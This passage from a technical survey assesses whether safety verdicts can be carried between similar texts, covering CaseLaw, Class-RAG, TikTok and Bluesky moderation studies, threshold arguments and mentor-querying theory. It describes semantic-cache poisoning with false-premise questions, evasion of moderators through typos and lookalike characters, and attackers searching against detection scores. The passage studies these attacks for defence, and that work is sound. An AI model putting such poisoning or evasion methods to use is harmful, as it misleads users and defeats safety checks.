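| Reasoning: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| Reasoning: SVAMP (school maths) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

For one model, the score kernel beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks, the tuned text kernel on four, and the raw text kernel on two. Results for the other 15 models are more mixed. On ToxicChat, the score kernel's error was at most 1.2 points for all 16 models, but the raw text kernel also beat random sampling for 10 of them. On DICES, even the score kernel did worse than random sampling for 5 of the 16.

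These figures are partly due to chance, because each kernel result comes from a single run with around fifteen judged prompts or fewer. In one variant, Huang and colleagues withheld all other models' results on the benchmark and assumed at the start that every prompt had a 50% chance of failure. The raw text kernel's error on ToxicChat then fell from 12.5 points to 0.3, although it used less information.

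Text similarity therefore explains little of the headline saving. Most of the saving comes from knowing how other models did on the same prompts, which helps a developer who tests many models on a fixed benchmark but not someone judging a text that no model has been scored on.

Huang and colleagues also tried embedding the prompt together with the step-by-step reasoning that the tested model writes before it answers. This cut the error from 12.5 points to 0.1 on ToxicChat and from 4.8 to 2.9 on Jigsaw, but left it almost unchanged on DICES. The model has to work through every prompt first, so the method saves human labelling but not computing.

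The evidence for text similarity is stronger when it is used to find failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the StrategyQA questions that ProEval picked with the raw text kernel, against 17% of questions picked at random. On GSM8K the figures were 30% and 7%. When another model wrote new maths problems modelled on ProEval's picks, 28% of them caused failures, compared with 6% when it worked from random examples. Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, so the results don't show that the method finds harmful behaviour. ProEval also used similarity only to choose which questions to judge, and a judge scored each one, so no verdict was carried over from one question to another.

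*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already used a Gaussian process on sentence embeddings to choose test prompts likely to draw offensive output from chatbots and image generators.

### CaseLaw: a vote among precedents

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that carries verdicts over. They developed it at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, to judge user posts. The system has a precedent library of labelled examples, whose labels decide the verdict on new content.

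A model called NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts, first fills in a form for each post. It copies word for word the six to eight passages most likely to matter for the verdict, and adds a summary of the main claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression, such as a complaint. The system then embeds the completed form instead of the post itself and retrieves the 16 most similar precedents.

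Each precedent has its own similarity threshold and counts only if the new post's similarity to it meets that threshold. Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.88 to a precedent with a threshold of 0.90, and 0.80 to a precedent with a threshold of 0.75. Only the second precedent counts, even though it is less similar to the post. The post gets the most common label among the precedents that count. If none count, the post goes to a human moderator.

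Lu and colleagues set each precedent's threshold by checking how many harmful posts the precedent would catch and how many safe ones it would wrongly flag. Precedents in which the harm is only implied get higher thresholds. SafeOpt uses a single constant L to limit how fast safety can change anywhere. CaseLaw's thresholds in effect allow safety to change faster around some texts than others, but they were chosen by testing them on sample posts, and no proof supports them.

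To test the system, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about relations between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted them into four levels, from safe to high-risk, by how strongly each post set the sexes against each other. The library held 40,000 of the posts, and the researchers used the rest to set thresholds and run tests.

They then added exemptions to the policy, which lowered the risk level of posts such as laments about a lost relationship, general legal information, and factual accounts of one person's behaviour. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their text.

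Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. The figures below are averages over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision / recall before the change | Precision / recall after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
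| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw leads its two rivals by about five to seven points before the policy change and by much more afterwards. The rivals' drop is roughly what a system would lose if it kept applying the old policy, since it would get most of the relabelled posts wrong and these are a fifth of the total. The result shows that CaseLaw adapts once moderators have corrected its library, but not that it would beat a model retrained on the corrected labels.

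For high-risk posts, recall fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, so after the change the system didn't correctly label about one in six. Not all of these misses are false acceptances, because some posts may have received a lower risk level, and Lu and colleagues also count a post referred to a person as a miss. They don't report how many posts the system referred, which matters because people have to review them.

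Their other tests show how much the form contributes. On 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, the system found 64.6% of the unsafe posts when it embedded the original text, in a task where guessing would find half. Embedding a summary raised this to 72.5%, and embedding NoteCap's form raised it to 85.2%. On CoPro, a public dataset that pairs unsafe prompts for image generators with safe rewrites, embedding the form instead of the original text raised the share of unsafe prompts found from 65.8% to 87.9%. In both cases, plain text similarity predicted harm poorly, and most of the improvement came from a model that had learned which parts of a text matter for harm.

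The library's contents also matter. Lu and colleagues measured this effect with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%.

- With 1,000 precedents, F1 was 64.0%. It rose to 83.8% with 40,000, which is a lot of human judgments for one narrow subject.
- With eight times as many precedents for the most common label as for the rarest, F1 dropped to 69.3%. Recall on the worst-served label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Unsafe posts are usually rare, so a library that simply reflected the site's traffic would have this problem.
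- When three quarters of the precedents had near-duplicates in the library, F1 dropped to 69.5%. This fits the Gaussian process arithmetic above, in which judging a near-copy of a text adds little information.

### Earlier systems at Meta and TikTok

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed the system used in that comparison as a way to screen prompts for Meta's generative AI products. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with a short explanation. A fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3 then makes its own judgment of the prompt, using the four examples as guidance.

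Chen and colleagues showed that adding examples can improve such a system without retraining. On I2P++, a dataset unlike the training data, adding 1,691 labelled examples to the library raised the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.229 to 0.791.

That is a large gain, but the test was favourable because the new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts. I2P++ also takes its unsafe prompts from one source and its safe ones from ordinary photo captions, so a system could score well by telling the two styles apart.

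Another experiment tested whether the model follows its precedents. Chen and colleagues swapped the safe and unsafe labels on all the examples in the library and removed the explanations. The verdict flipped on 99.5% of the safe prompts but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught it to recognise unsafe content regardless of the library's labels.

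A moderator can therefore easily use the library to forbid something new but will struggle to use it to permit something. This may explain why Class-RAG's recall on safe posts fell from 85.3% to 69.3% after Xiaohongshu's policy change, which consisted entirely of exemptions. CaseLaw doesn't have this problem because its judgments depend only on the labels. For the same reason, it would miss a harmful post whose nearest precedents are wrongly labelled.

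*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok has used similarity to find videos in harmful trends, where many users post variations on the same video. Moderators or an algorithm pick a few seed videos from the trend, and the system compares every new video with them. Depending on the similarity, it may flag the new video for review, restrict it or escalate it. It also monitors how many of the retrieved videos are relevant and adjusts the seeds and thresholds accordingly.

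Liang and colleagues found that visual similarity was not enough, because videos that look alike can carry different risks. They trained their own embedding models on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. The training moves videos with the same risk label closer together and moves similar-looking videos with different labels further apart. This gives the embedding the same advantage as the film vectors in the SafeOpt test.

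In four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the 200 videos nearest to the seeds under this embedding were relevant. With CLIP, a widely used method that learns without risk labels, the range was 9% to 56%. The labels don't account for the whole difference, though, because MoCo, which also learns without them, reached 65% to 82%.

Once in use, the system found at least 95% of the videos in each of three trends, while TikTok's existing classifier found less than 3%. It dealt with a new trend within a day, whereas updating the classifier took five days on average, and it cut the cost of handling trends by more than 80%. However, the system had seed videos from each trend, while the classifier had never seen any videos from those trends. Trends also suit this method unusually well because, as Liang and colleagues note, their videos often form dense clusters.

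### Quick updates, visible reasons and consistency

The advantage claimed for all three moderation systems is speed. Chen and colleagues say that changing Class-RAG's library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days or weeks. Those times cover only the technical step. Xiaohongshu's policy change affected a fifth of all posts, so roughly 8,000 of the 40,000 precedents would have needed new labels. CaseLaw can search for the precedents likely to be affected, but moderators still have to read them and decide how to label them.

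A library also lets a moderator see why a post received its verdict. In CaseLaw, the moderator can look up the precedents whose labels were counted and the recorded reason for each label. Those reasons explain only the old cases, so the moderator still has to check whether they apply to the new post. Class-RAG trains its model to cite examples and explain its verdict. In use, the model outputs only the verdict to save time, so a moderator can see the retrieved examples but not an explanation.

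Lu and colleagues also argue that precedents make moderation more consistent, since a language model may judge the same post differently each time. Comparing embeddings and counting votes always gives the same result, but having a model fill in the form first may not. They had several models fill in the form five times for each post. With GPT-6.1-sol, the five nearest precedents changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones, while with NoteCap they never changed.

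This repeatability applies to identical posts, but people who want to evade moderation alter theirs. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising prompts with typos, extra spaces or lookalike characters. Class-RAG scored perfectly on the original prompts from its own dataset, but 0.877 with typos and 0.805 with lookalike characters. The examples did help, since the same Llama model without retrieval scored 0.811 and 0.697.

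### Examples against written rules on Bluesky

A platform can also give a language model its written policy and ask for a verdict. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared this with giving the model past decisions. They used 4,000 Bluesky posts, which members of their team labelled by hand.

On randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Using examples was slower and more expensive because the model had to process dozens of earlier posts, many with images, for every new one. The open model Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with examples, and the leading commercial models cost roughly three times as much. A written policy is also quick to edit, which weakens the argument that examples are needed for fast updates. CaseLaw avoids this extra processing because no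 language model reads its precedents when a new post comes in.

Majumdar and colleagues chose examples in three ways: at random, by closeness to the average post with a given label, and by similarity to the post under review. Most models did best with examples close to the average. Surprisingly, performance fell sharply with the most similar examples, because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude.

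One possible cause is the source of the examples. All the similar posts were ones that Bluesky had moderated, while the ten safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. The model would therefore see a harmless but blunt post alongside many similar posts labelled harmful and no similar posts labelled safe. Class-RAG retrieves the nearest examples of both kinds, so the result may be evidence against this selection method more than against using precedents in general.

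In the same study, Majumdar and colleagues examined the 1,000 posts that most resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had left alone. Of these, 34.6% were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. The similar posts were thus about 13 times as likely to be unsafe, which makes similarity useful for choosing which posts to review. But if Bluesky had carried its verdicts over to all 1,000 posts, it would have removed 654 safe posts to catch 346 unsafe ones.

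The true share of unsafe posts among lookalikes is probably higher, because this sample leaves out the ones Bluesky had already caught. But some of the original verdicts were doubtful. The team judged 16.3% of the moderated posts to be safe, and carrying over the verdict from one of those would have spread the mistake.

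## The case against: similar texts can need different verdicts

The Bluesky result could be due to a poor embedding or a badly chosen library. Other objections apply to any rule that gives a text the verdict of a similar text, whichever embedding it uses.

### Why a threshold can fail

The argument that Zhang and colleagues make about semantic caches, which reuse stored answers, works equally well for verdicts. Let k be a judged text, and let s(k, x) be its similarity to another text x, by any measure. A threshold τ then gives two sets:

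- Accepted(k) contains every text x with s(k, x) ≥ τ.
- Valid(k) contains every text x for which the verdict on k would be correct.

Ideally the two sets would be identical. Now suppose that b is in Valid(k) and c is not, but c is at least as similar to k as b is. The proof that no threshold can separate them takes two lines:

1. If τ admits b, then s(k, b) ≥ τ.
2. Since s(k, c) ≥ s(k, b), it follows that s(k, c) ≥ τ, so τ also admits c.

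Every threshold therefore either excludes b needlessly or gives c the wrong verdict. In the radiator example, k, b and c are texts A, B and C. A better similarity measure helps only if it reverses the order of b and c. Finding out how often real measures get that order wrong requires testing them.

Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that poison a chatbot's cache of answers. An attacker asks, "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" The chatbot accepts the false year and answers with a date in 1945, which the cache stores. When another user asks for Blackwell's date of death, the embedding model e5 gives the two questions a cosine similarity of 0.974, so the user gets the wrong date. Two harmless versions of a question about the longest English word, one of which starts with "Please tell me", have a similarity of only 0.939. Any single cutoff low enough to match the harmless pair also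 matches the poisoned pair.

In tests with about 800 attacks of this subtle kind, when a legitimate match was randomly paired with a poisoned one, the legitimate match had the higher cosine 84% of the time. Raising the cutoff until it rejected 5% of legitimate matches stopped 95.5% of cruder attacks, which used injected instructions and machine-optimised strings, but only 24% of the subtle ones. Attackers wrote all these queries to score high on similarity, so their scores overlap with legitimate ones more than they would by chance. People who want to get harmful text past a moderator have the same incentive.

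Similar texts can also need different answers when they are ordinary queries. Zhang and colleagues replayed real prompts and counted two as a match when their cosine similarity reached 0.90. The stored answer was right for 15.8% of matches among open-ended chatbot prompts and 14.2% among web searches.

### What changes when verdicts replace answers

Those percentages would overstate the problem for safety judgments. Questions about two different mountains need different answers, but both answers can be safe. Because there are only two possible verdicts, Valid(k) for a correctly judged safe text contains every other safe text, so many more of the possible matches are correct.

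The test that comes closest to a safety verdict uses prompts that ask for a one-word label. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026) compiled 45,000 such prompts in *vCache*, including ones that ask whether a video review is friendly. When Zhang and colleagues replayed these prompts, 53.3% of the matches had the right label. This is a weak result because 20,000 of the prompts are yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, and a random match on those would be right half the time.

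On the same prompts, Schroeder and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.84 when reusing a label was correct and 0.85 when it was wrong. These averages probably exaggerate the overlap, because their system, vCache, checks whether a label was reusable only when reuse is too uncertain and it runs the language model again. The averages therefore leave out many easy cases.

A high share of correct matches wouldn't be enough to show that safety verdicts can be carried over, either. If 999 out of 1,000 replies are safe, a rule that calls everything safe is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one unsafe reply. None of these cache experiments measured the share of unsafe texts that are given a safe verdict carried over from a similar text, which is the relevant figure for safety.

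### A chain of small edits

A rule for carrying verdicts over between similar texts can be right for almost every pair and still go badly wrong when applied repeatedly. Suppose 24 instructions for filling a baby's bath differ only in the water temperature, which rises from 37 °C to 60 °C in one-degree steps. The first is safe, and the last would scald the baby within seconds. Because the series starts with a safe instruction, the first unsafe one must come right after a safe one.

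*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general version. Any finite series of scores that starts on the safe side of a threshold and doesn't end there contains two adjacent scores on different sides. The proof doesn't depend on embeddings or smoothness, so the result holds for any choice of either.

The same reasoning appears in the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how many grains of wheat make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that philosophers call a word "tolerant" if a tiny difference never changes whether it applies. If "safe" were tolerant, the verdict on 37 °C would carry over one degree at a time to 60 °C. Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, and others think they have none. Moderators don't need to settle this, because a judge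 who has to call each instruction either safe or unsafe will switch verdicts somewhere in the series.

The danger is greatest for a system that uses carried-over judgments as precedents. Such a system can drift from 37 °C to 60 °C without anyone reading a second text. A system that compares new texts only with directly judged ones can't drift like this, but it will still make a mistake if the judged text is just on the safe side of the line and the new one is just over it.

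SafeOpt limits drift by using up a safety margin. In the earlier example, the margin lets a verdict carry over a total distance of about 0.4, whether in one step or a hundred, before a new judgment is needed.

The chain argument has two weaknesses. First, a similarity rule measures distance, not the number of edits. One can turn any text into any other by changing one word at a time, but some of those changes may move the embedding a long way. If every route from safe to unsafe texts includes a jump longer than the rule allows, repeated use of the rule never carries a safe verdict to an unsafe text. Second, where harm increases gradually, a mistake at the boundary matters little, because bathwater one degree over the limit is hardly more dangerous than bathwater just under it. By contrast, replacing "cold" with "hot" in the radiator advice turns safe advice into advice that leads to a serious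 burn.

### One wrong label and 200 neighbours

Carrying verdicts over also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 200 similar texts are all unsafe, and a judge wrongly calls an unsafe text safe 2% of the time. If the judge reads each text separately and the errors are independent, 4 will pass on average, and the chance that more than 10 pass is about 1 in 400.

Now suppose the judge reads one other unsafe text from the same group, and all 200 get the same verdict as that text. There is a 98% chance that none pass and a 2% chance that all do. The average number that pass is still 4, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 28.

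| | 200 separate judgments | One judgment carried over to 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false acceptances | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 28 |
| Chance of at least one | 98% | 2% |
| Chance of more than ten | 0.25% | 2% |
| Chance of all 200 | practically zero | 2% |

Whether it is better to carry a verdict over depends on the harm. If the texts are 200 versions of one dangerous recipe, and a single copy is enough to do the damage, carrying the verdict over is much safer. If they are 200 abusive messages to different people, the expected number of victims is the same either way, but one wrong verdict, carried over, leaves the whole group unprotected.

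Correlated errors also help attackers. An attacker who finds one text that passes can expect its neighbours to pass too, whereas each neighbour would have only a 2% chance if judged independently. But a moderator who discovers the bad label can correct all 200 verdicts at once.

The comparison makes separate judgments look too good in one respect, because real judges tend to repeat their errors, as the guard model does when it misses coded insults. If the errors on any two of the 200 texts have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for separate judgments rises from 2 to 9.

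The estimate of 4 wrong verdicts per 200 texts is also too low, because it assumes that all the neighbours deserve the same verdict. Suppose 5% of them don't. A neighbour then gets a wrong verdict if the label was wrong and the neighbour is typical, or if the label was right and the neighbour is an exception. The total error rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%, which is about 14 wrong verdicts per 200 texts.

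### Choosing among the accepted texts

Developers often choose among accepted replies by another measure, such as helpfulness, and this can favor unsafe replies that were accepted by mistake. Suppose 1% of accepted replies are unsafe, and helpfulness scores follow a bell curve. If unsafe replies score one standard deviation higher on average, perhaps because they give more specific instructions, then about 9% of the top 1% of replies by helpfulness are unsafe.

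Deliberate search has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker revise its queries after seeing their detection scores, the share of successful attacks among the accepted queries rose from 0.70% to 1.65%. An error rate measured on randomly chosen texts can therefore understate the error rate on the texts a developer or attacker ends up using.

### Thresholds don't transfer between embedding models

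A cutoff that works with one embedding model may be useless with another, because the average cosine similarity between unrelated queries is about 0 in MiniLM but around 0.7 in gte-base. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* ran a cache on gte-base with MiniLM's cutoff of 0.55, and the cache found a match for every query in all three datasets, which its dashboard would have shown as a perfect hit rate. A moderation system with this fault would give each new text the verdict of its nearest precedent, however unrelated the two were.

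The researchers then chose a new cutoff of 0.85 for gte-base, which is roughly the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour in that model, as 0.55 is in MiniLM. This made the experiment usable again, but the two models still behaved differently. With the same eviction rule and cache size, switching from MiniLM to gte-base raised the share of queries that found a match from 57% to 76% on chatbot prompts but lowered it from 60% to 55% on questions from Quora.

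Matching the medians also does not show whether the matches are good. At MiniLM's cutoff, a language model acting as judge rated only 2% to 4% of sampled matches on those two datasets as reusable. No human checked these verdicts, and the judge's instructions were strict. Still, the judge rated only 9% of even the closest tenth of the chatbot matches as reusable, though their typical cosine was 0.95. Many of these pairs were long prompts that shared a template but contained different material. A safety team that changes its embedding model therefore needs judged examples to set a new cutoff.

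A fixed cutoff can become less reliable even if the model stays the same. As a cache fills up, a new query is more likely to match a stored entry above the cutoff, so both reuse and errors increase. Schroeder and colleagues tested a cutoff of 0.99 on 150,000 web searches, and the cache answered 1.7% of them wrongly.

### What learned kernels and extra neighbours can fix

Defenders can reply that the threshold argument has no force against a rule that uses several judged texts instead of a single threshold around one. For example, suppose the embeddings are directions in a plane, with A at 0°, B at 20° and C at −10°. C has a cosine of 0.98 with A, and B has a cosine of 0.94, so no threshold around A can admit B and exclude C. But if a judge also reads a fourth text, D, at −15°, and calls it unsafe, each new text can take the verdict of its nearest judged neighbour. B then correctly takes A's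 verdict, and C correctly takes D's.

The solution depends on having a judged unsafe text close to C. Where unsafe texts are rare, finding such examples may take many judgments.

Giving each stored text its own threshold also helps. On the one-word-label prompts, Schroeder and colleagues found that the best threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.0 across stored prompts. On chatbot prompts, one shared cutoff of 0.99 let the cache reuse answers for 37% of queries with a 2.5% error rate. Separate thresholds raised reuse to 70% with a 2.6% error rate. Separate thresholds fix cases like the Blackwell question, where the two matches involve different stored queries, but not the case of A, B and C, where both comparisons are with the same text.

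A learned kernel can fix that case by making B more similar to A than C is. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of embeddings from other attacks and tested it on the subtle ones. With the cutoff set to reject about 5% of legitimate matches, the classifier stopped 61.5% of the subtle attacks. Cosine similarity alone stopped 24%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the classifier's figure includes only attacks that had produced a wrong answer and matched a user's query.

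The classifier was much worse at telling successful attacks from failed ones. It ranked a successful attack above a failed one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It had probably learned to recognise the style of an attack more than the wrong answer itself.

No amount of training on embeddings can restore information that the embeddings have lost. Let X be the original texts, Z their embeddings and Y the correct decision about whether to carry the verdict over. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as

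I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z),

where I(Y; Z) is the information that the embeddings give about the correct decision, and the last term is what someone could still learn from the texts after seeing the embeddings. In the extreme case where A and C have identical embeddings, every rule that uses only embeddings must treat them the same. Recovering the difference means going back to the words.

Extra neighbours also reduce the damage from a wrong label. If three judged texts vote and each has an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. In the example of 200 texts, this cuts the average number of false acceptances from 4 to about 0.24, but it requires three judgments instead of one. The vote doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on all three, or if the labels are right but the new text is an exception.

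The chain argument still holds in a weaker form. Whatever the kernel, two neighbouring texts in the bath series must have different verdicts. A learned kernel can place them far enough apart that neither verdict is carried over to the other, but it has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe texts from judgments on texts near that boundary. Selection is harder to counter, because if a rule still accepts some unsafe texts, a developer ranking texts or an attacker searching through them can find one.

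## The middle view: using similarity to decide when to ask

A more modest approach uses a new text's distance from texts already judged to decide whether someone needs to judge it, rather than to decide the verdict. CaseLaw uses a simple version of this, sending a post to a person when no precedent is close enough. Plaut and colleagues developed a theory of the approach, and designers of answer caches have built working versions.

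### A mentor who can be asked

In this theory, an agent receives a long series of inputs one at a time. For each input, it either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

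Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's success by its regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through the series minus the agent's chance. They want total regret to approach zero as the series gets longer, along with the share of inputs on which the agent asks the mentor. For moderation, the inputs would be texts, the actions would be accepting and rejecting, and the mentor would be a trusted judge.

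### Local generalization

The agent needs some reason to rely on old answers. Let S(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action on x. Local generalization is the assumption that some constant L satisfies, for all inputs x and x′,

|S(x, m(x)) − S(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs. Both terms on the left concern the same input, x. They compare the mentor's action for x with the action the mentor chose for x′. In words, borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby input must cost little, and the permitted cost grows with the distance.

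Local generalization can hold even when harm itself is not smooth. SafeOpt's Lipschitz condition compares one score at two different texts, so it fails if danger jumps between neighbours. Suppose two people send a chatbot nearly the same description of chest pain, and one has a heart attack while the other has a torn aorta, which is much more often fatal. The chance of avoiding a death drops sharply from one message to the other, but the mentor would tell both people to call an ambulance, so the left side of the formula is zero.

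The implication does hold in the other direction. If the payoff of every fixed action changes smoothly with the input, and the mentor always takes the best action, then local generalization follows, with a constant at most twice the smoothness constant. At x′, the mentor's action for x′ is at least as good as its action for x. Moving from x′ to x changes the payoff of each action only slightly, so the action for x′ is still nearly as good at x.

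In content moderation, the assumption matters only where the verdict changes, and how much it matters depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A small L is enough for the baby-bath series, where a mistake at the boundary does little harm, but the radiator advice may need a large one.

### Why nearby answers are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make it safe to stop asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose share of queries tends to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as the series grows. That means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and sees all the inputs in advance.

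The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. If the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. With L = 1, the risk of the risky action is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the edges, so local generalization holds throughout. Because the tosses are independent, asking about one section gives no information about the next.

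Suppose an agent faces a million random inputs and asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and in those the agent guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of getting through the whole series is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction requires each action to be dangerous in some cases, as with advice to take or skip a dose of medicine. If rejecting were always harmless, a moderator could avoid catastrophe by rejecting everything.

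### Conditions under which the agent can ask less and less

This result does not apply if the mentor's behaviour has enough structure to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each input, belongs to a class of policies known to the agent. They also require one of two conditions.

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the opponent picks each input after seeing the earlier guesses and some policy in the class fits all the answers. For rules of the form "reject baths above a certain temperature", applied to the 24 whole-degree baths from 37 °C to 60 °C, it is four. If any fraction of a degree is allowed, there is no limit, because the opponent can keep choosing temperatures between the last accepted and the first rejected one.
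- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smoothed. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For the temperature rules it is one, because no such rule accepts a hotter bath and rejects a cooler one. Smoothed inputs are random, and no group of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

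Deliberate attacks require the Littlestone condition, because someone who words a text precisely to get past a moderator is not drawing it from a smoothed distribution. Both conditions also require the judge's verdicts to match some policy in the known class exactly, which nobody has shown for human judgments of harm.

The algorithm itself is short.

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
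2. On each new input, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw one policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and note the action it proposes.
4. Among the stored inputs on which the mentor took that same action, find the nearest. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store both.
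5. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

The algorithm uses similarity only to decide whether to ask, while the drawn policy proposes the action. Suppose the stored texts include the cold-engine advice, which the judge accepted, and the hot-engine version comes in. If the policy proposes rejecting it, the algorithm looks for a rejected text nearby, finds none and asks. If the policy proposes accepting it, the algorithm finds the cold-engine text nearby and accepts the dangerous advice without asking. So the algorithm still makes this mistake if the policies haven't yet learned the difference.

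The proof multiplies two limits. The weights keep down the number of times the agent departs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the cost of each departure to L times the set distance. For a series of T inputs described by n numbers each, the total regret is at most of the order of

(D × L/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

where D is the Littlestone or VC dimension, and σ drops out under the Littlestone condition. The number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from similar factors. Regret and the share of queries both go to zero, but very slowly when n is large. The table shows this for a billion inputs. Its last two columns leave out logarithms and all factors other than T, so only the trend is informative.

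| Numbers per input | Distance beyond which the algorithm asks | Regret term | Query share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 384 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 99% |

For text embeddings of length 1, the distance of 0.95 in the last row corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.55. Even unrelated queries are usually closer than that in gte-base, so the distance check would hardly ever trigger, and almost all the protection would have to come from the learned policies.

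### What a minimal pair does to the bound

The algorithm doesn't use L, so nobody has to estimate it before starting. But L multiplies the regret bound, and a minimal pair can make L very large. If accepting the hot-engine text would certainly cause a catastrophe, and its cosine with the accepted text is 0.99, the distance is 0.14 and L must be at least 1/0.14, or about 7. At a cosine of 0.9999, L must be at least about 71. If the embeddings are identical, no finite L is large enough.

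Longer experience can make up for a large L, but with five numbers per text, a tenfold increase in L requires about 10^11 times as many texts to keep the bound the same. This is because the distance check can separate the pair only when the set distance is smaller than the gap between them. A gap of 0.14 requires a series of about 47,000 texts, and a gap of 0.014 requires about 15 billion.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible in general even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs.

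*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) responds to the problem of minimal pairs by arguing that the agent doesn't have to know the right embedding, as long as one exists and the agent can find the distance to the nearest relevant stored input. The paper uses spots on X-rays as an example. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would put a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot close together, and local generalization might fail. A better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

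This concedes a good deal to the critics of similarity. One could always satisfy the assumption by adding the judge's verdict to the embedding as an extra number, but computing that number would mean judging the text. The assumption is useful when a distance that is easy to compute already separates the texts that need different verdicts. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm relies on computing distances perfectly, and compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

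### Irreversible environments

The 2025 paper also addresses the agent that avoids catastrophe by rejecting everything. It adds a reward that the agent has to earn, and lets each action affect which situations come next. The agent gets a single attempt, with no reset after a mistake. It cannot solve this problem without help, because one untried action may lead to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

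Here regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the total the agent earns. If a mistake on the first step reduces the agent's reward on every later step, regret includes all of those losses. Many earlier definitions compared the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent had reached, so an agent stuck in a hopeless situation could count as doing well.

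The proof has three steps. The first turns a method that learns from seeing every correct answer into one that learns from a random sample of answers. The second adds the distance check, which makes the method avoid catastrophe. The third extends the result to total reward without changing the algorithm. If the algorithm's regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, its regret in total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R. Because R tends to zero, the average reward per step approaches the mentor's. Local generalization now has to hold for what happens next, so a mentor's action borrowed from a similar situation must lead to nearly the same distribution of later situations.

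According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent's questions have to cover an n-dimensional space. It suggests starting with a set of past answers. In moderation, that set would be a precedent library.

### vCache: asking at random, with an error budget

Answer caches face the same choice on a smaller scale. For each stored prompt, the vCache system by Schroeder and colleagues keeps a record of earlier prompts that had this one as their nearest neighbour, with their similarity and whether the stored answer would have been right for them. Through these points it fits an S-shaped curve,

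P = 1/(1 + e^(−r(s − t))),

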